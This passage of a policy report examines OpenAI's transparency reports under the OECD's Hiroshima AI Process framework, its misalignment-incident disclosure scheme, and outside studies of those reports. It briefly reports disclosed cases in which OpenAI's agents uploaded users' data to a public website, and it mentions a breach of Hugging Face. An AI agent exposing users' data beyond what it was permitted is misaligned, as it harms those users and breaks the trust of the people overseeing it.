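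Under the scheme, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI will report a case publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose a case can take it to senior leaders. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI leans towards disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

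This is far more specific than the 2025 answer. An outsider can now compare the date of a disclosure with a published limit, at least for the simpler cases. But the scheme covers misalignment and not, for example, criminals' misuse of a model, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. OpenAI's staff decide which track a case belongs on, and the cases most likely to affect outsiders have no fixed deadline.

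There is no sign that the Hiroshima AI Process prompted the change. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no "industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards" existed. That description fits the Code, but it fits the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI less well. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it.

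OpenAI had already published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which covers the detection, investigation and external reporting of "critical" safety incidents. The framework also includes risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The September scheme extends disclosure to behaviour that may be far from critical. Five days after launching the scheme, OpenAI used *Building standards for the next phase of AI* to call for common incident reporting protocols across countries.

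### The second report

OpenAI's second report came out on 2 October 2026, 16 days after the incident scheme. The OECD lists the report's period as the third quarter of 2026, but the listing does not show whether OpenAI changed its answer on incidents or mentioned the scheme.

The switch to version 2.0 makes comparison with 2025 harder. For example, the OECD now asks directly about the risks of AI agents and how companies control them (Russo and Choi, 2026, *Governing agentic AI*). The 2025 form had no separate question on agents, and OpenAI's only specific statement then about controlling them was that it monitors advanced agents in real time to enforce safe behaviour.

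## What have observers concluded from the reports?

OpenAI's first report was one of 25 from 2025, and researchers have mostly studied these reports as a group. Three teams have published substantial studies. They broadly agree that the reports usefully show how companies organise their work on AI risk, but that the answers are hard to compare or confirm.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analysed 20 submissions. Later OECD pages, including *Inside AI risk management* from November 2026, suggest that the paper covered 25, but that is the total for the whole year. The September paper cannot have covered all 25, because Amazon's report did not appear until 31 October.

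*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, University of Tokyo, 2025) draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 companies to file, seven of them Japanese and four American, including OpenAI. The researchers spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company in April and May 2025, usually interviewing the people who had drafted its answers. In a few cases, which they did not identify, they spoke only to someone at the company's Japanese branch. Interviewees gave their own views anonymously, so none of their remarks can be traced to OpenAI.

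The broadest study is by Bogen and colleagues, who published it in January 2026 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. They read 24 submissions, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society representatives, and practitioners at major developers and deployers. Unlike the other two teams, they sought out people who had never filed a report or barely knew of the scheme.

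The survey's answers do not represent the AI industry, because the team recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. However, some of the study's sharpest criticism concerns large developers.

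The only finding Bogen and colleagues make about OpenAI by name is the length of its report, which they list in the annex with all the others. OpenAI's report was 30 pages long, the fourth longest of the 24, behind those of Microsoft, TELUS Digital and Salesforce. The median was 17.5 pages, and no Japanese company wrote more than 18. The study's other findings that bear on OpenAI are about groups it belongs to.

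### What companies say they do

The OECD's findings are mostly favourable. According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of its paper, companies use several layers of protection, from filtering training data to moderating what a model produces. Many test their systems by attacking them. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. This description fits OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

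Larger technology companies tend to have more advanced methods, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but the OECD (2025) found that, apart from some large firms, few use watermarks, cryptographic signatures or content credentials to label AI-generated content. OpenAI is one of the few that use such tools.

Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish system cards or similar documents, whereas those that sell to other businesses put much of the information in contracts, which the public can't read. Companies commonly cooperate with universities and governments, but their cooperation with civil society groups is less developed.

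The OECD summary concludes that transparency is "becoming a norm, not an exception", but the evidence for this is weak. Twenty organisations volunteered, and a company with little safety work to show could stay out. The OECD also has an interest in the scheme's success because it runs it, and its staff did not check whether the answers were true. The summary is better evidence of which practices companies are willing to claim in public than of what the industry does.

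### Long answers with little to measure

Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers "high-level and difficult to verify", even when they were more detailed than other companies' answers. Most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in force from pilots and plans. They described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave results, such as error rates or scores on standard tests.

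OpenAI's report contains more numbers than many others, but its numbers have the same weakness. The figures for GPT-4o's outside testers measure how much effort OpenAI put in, not how many serious flaws the testers found or how many OpenAI fixed before launch.

Bogen and colleagues describe two patterns among developers of foundation models. Some wrote expansively about governance but relied heavily on documents they had published at their own discretion, "like preparedness frameworks, system cards, and policy documents", and remained vague about how the policies work in practice. This description fits OpenAI well. Others gave short, uniform answers and referred readers to links.

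Somewhat paradoxically, the companies with the most staff and public scrutiny can give less detail in their reports than smaller ones do. Small companies have fewer published documents to cite, so they tend to explain themselves in the report. OpenAI made extensive use of links and also referred readers back to earlier answers. Each practice appeared in about a third of all submissions.

Bogen and colleagues accept that linking to existing policies is established practice, but object that it makes reports harder to compare, both between companies and over time. They would have companies answer within the form, even by copying and pasting, and briefly explain what each link contains. Linking has a fair defence, since a company that already publishes a detailed policy has little reason to write it out again for each of the several reporting schemes that now exist.

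They also partly blame the OECD's questions. Many were about whether an organisation does something, which invites a general yes. For instance, companies reported having policies on privacy but gave little detail about how they obscure personal information in training data. Better follow-up questions might cover who decides in a high-risk case, or whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure. OpenAI's 2025 account of its launch reviews only partly answers the first of these.

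Under another proposal, companies would disclose whether anyone independent has audited parts of their report, who did it, when, and what they found. OpenAI, for example, would describe the results of its yearly security audit. Ema and colleagues are more cautious and think external audits might work better outside the Hiroshima AI Process. The two positions are compatible, since a company can report on an audit it commissioned for another purpose.

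### Why companies file, and what they get out of it

Ema and colleagues found that companies write the reports for different readers. Some want to show the G7 and the OECD that they follow emerging international norms. Others hope to gain regulators' trust and influence future rules. Companies that sell to businesses use the report to answer customers' questions about risk and responsibility, while others write for shareholders, students looking for jobs, or the general public. Many also value the report's effect on their own staff.

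This variety helps explain why the reports differ so much. A report for engineers at a client company needs technical detail that a student could not follow. Ema and colleagues therefore propose that each organisation state its main audience at the start of its report. Companies were also unsure what to describe. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 reports about company-wide practices, ten that combined these with details of particular models, and one that focused on models.

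The OECD defends this flexibility by saying that it let very different organisations take part. The 24 submissions came from 18 large organisations, three medium-sized ones and three with fewer than ten employees. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. A stricter form might have kept such organisations out. But this argument is much stronger for a small consultancy than for OpenAI, which builds the systems the G7 had in mind and has the staff to answer precise questions about them.

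Supporters also argue that filling in the form is useful in itself. Several participants told the OECD that doing so clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Reporting Framework*, cites such benefits as evidence that the scheme does more than inform the public. These benefits are plausible, particularly for companies that had never collected the information in one place.

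It is hard to know how large the effect is because the evidence comes from companies' own accounts. Some companies told Ema and colleagues that they had mainly reorganised information that was already public. Bogen and colleagues surveyed filers on whether the process had encouraged changes to internal policies, but their published study does not include a count of the answers. There is also no public evidence that filing changed anything at OpenAI.

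Seventeen organisations helped to develop the questionnaire. Ema and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Mistral among them. OpenAI had filed a report by late 2025, but Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 had done so. They suggest that governments and large customers could give companies more reason to report by taking good reports into account when they choose suppliers.

Low awareness is another obstacle. Around half of respondents to the Brookings survey knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness in the AI industry may well be lower, since people on AI policy mailing lists are more likely than most to have heard of it. One Tokyo interviewee thought interest from shareholders and institutional investors could strongly motivate companies.

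### The dispute over scoring

On 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking to a meeting of companies, officials and academics in Tokyo. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from filing, and that the scheme should instead give "credit for transparency efforts". By July, they had put this position in a slide headed "Report should Promote Transparency – Not Scoring", in Ema Lab, University of Tokyo's *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025).

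The OECD heard the same objection from participants, who added that ranking could penalise honesty. The worry is reasonable, because a careless scorer might rate a company that writes three vague paragraphs about detecting insider threats above one that admits it has no process for doing so. But some of the objectors represented companies that would be ranked.

This objection is also in tension with a common argument for taking part. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce presents reporting as a way to compete. But customers can reward a company for being more open only if they can tell that it is. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that companies with strong practices gain little from reports that nobody can compare, while those with gaps may prefer that the reports remain impossible to compare.

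The December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies independently of the OECD, gave OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data. The OECD, by contrast, published OpenAI's own answer about data without judging whether it was enough.

The score measures only disclosure. It does not mean that OpenAI acquires data carelessly or illegally, and a company could score well by openly describing poor practices. Such an index largely avoids penalising honesty, because an unflattering answer earns as much credit as a flattering one. The objection that honesty is penalised is more persuasive against a ranking of how safe companies are, because someone would have to judge the companies' practices from their own descriptions.

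### Early findings from the 2026 reports

Version 2.0 of the questionnaire addresses some of the complaints about comparing reports, and the OECD's first articles on the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026 use its tick-box answers. OpenAI's second report is one of the 31.

In *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, the OECD's Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks that agents bring, and 16 described how they include agents in risk management over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to.

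The last figure matters because agents can cause harm through what they are connected to. A test of the model alone may not reveal that an agent will upload a user's data to a public website, as OpenAI's models did in two of the cases it disclosed in September. The totals do not show whether OpenAI is one of the eight. A company does not have to be large to check for such risks. One with fewer than ten employees reported that it checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and what the product could do without a person acting.

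These numbers still depend on what the organisations said about themselves. An organisation may assess whole systems but not be counted among the eight because it didn't mention doing so. Some of the eight may also do these assessments badly.

### What a voluntary report adds to binding rules

When the OECD launched the first questionnaire, few laws required AI developers to publish anything comparable. The EU and California now require disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, and New York also has a disclosure law. On 28 May 2026, the day the OECD launched version 2.0, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the EU and California requirements.

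In some respects this document is more precise than OpenAI's 2025 report to the OECD. OpenAI defines severe harms to include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological threats, and for loss of control, with examples of what a model could do at each tier. OpenAI also acknowledges that its approach to harmful manipulation is still "exploratory".

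The voluntary OECD report covers more subjects than the Frontier Governance Framework, which deals with catastrophic and "systemic" risks. The OECD also asks about copyright, content labels, bias and the social uses of AI. Its report also covers companies that only use AI, which would have little to file under a law for frontier developers. The OECD report is public, whereas OpenAI publishes only a summary of its safety and security framework under the EU's code of practice. In principle the public could learn more from an OECD report, although the ban on confidential information limits how much.

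The main argument in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, is that the two kinds of reporting fit together. The article describes a comparison by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that the EU's AI Act or its code of practice also covers. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it for the OECD. The article gives its authors' views, not necessarily the OECD's.

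Of the 80% of questions that overlap with the EU rules, only 58% have "strong or partial alignment" with them, or about 46% of the whole questionnaire. A company can use evidence gathered for the EU to help fill in the OECD's form, but filing the form does not fulfil its duties under EU law. The easier it is for a company like OpenAI to reuse existing material, the less new information readers are likely to get.

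Voluntary reports could add the most on incidents, because the binding rules have gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, uses OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as an example. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. According to GovAI, the public learned of this and other recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI developers, the companies affected and government testers.

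An annual questionnaire about a company's general practices is poorly suited to filling this gap. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to events, such as a major incident or a large jump in capability, instead of to a fixed schedule. Such a rule would probably have required OpenAI to update its report in the summer of 2026 because of the Hugging Face breach. At that time, OpenAI's only published answer on incidents was from April 2025.
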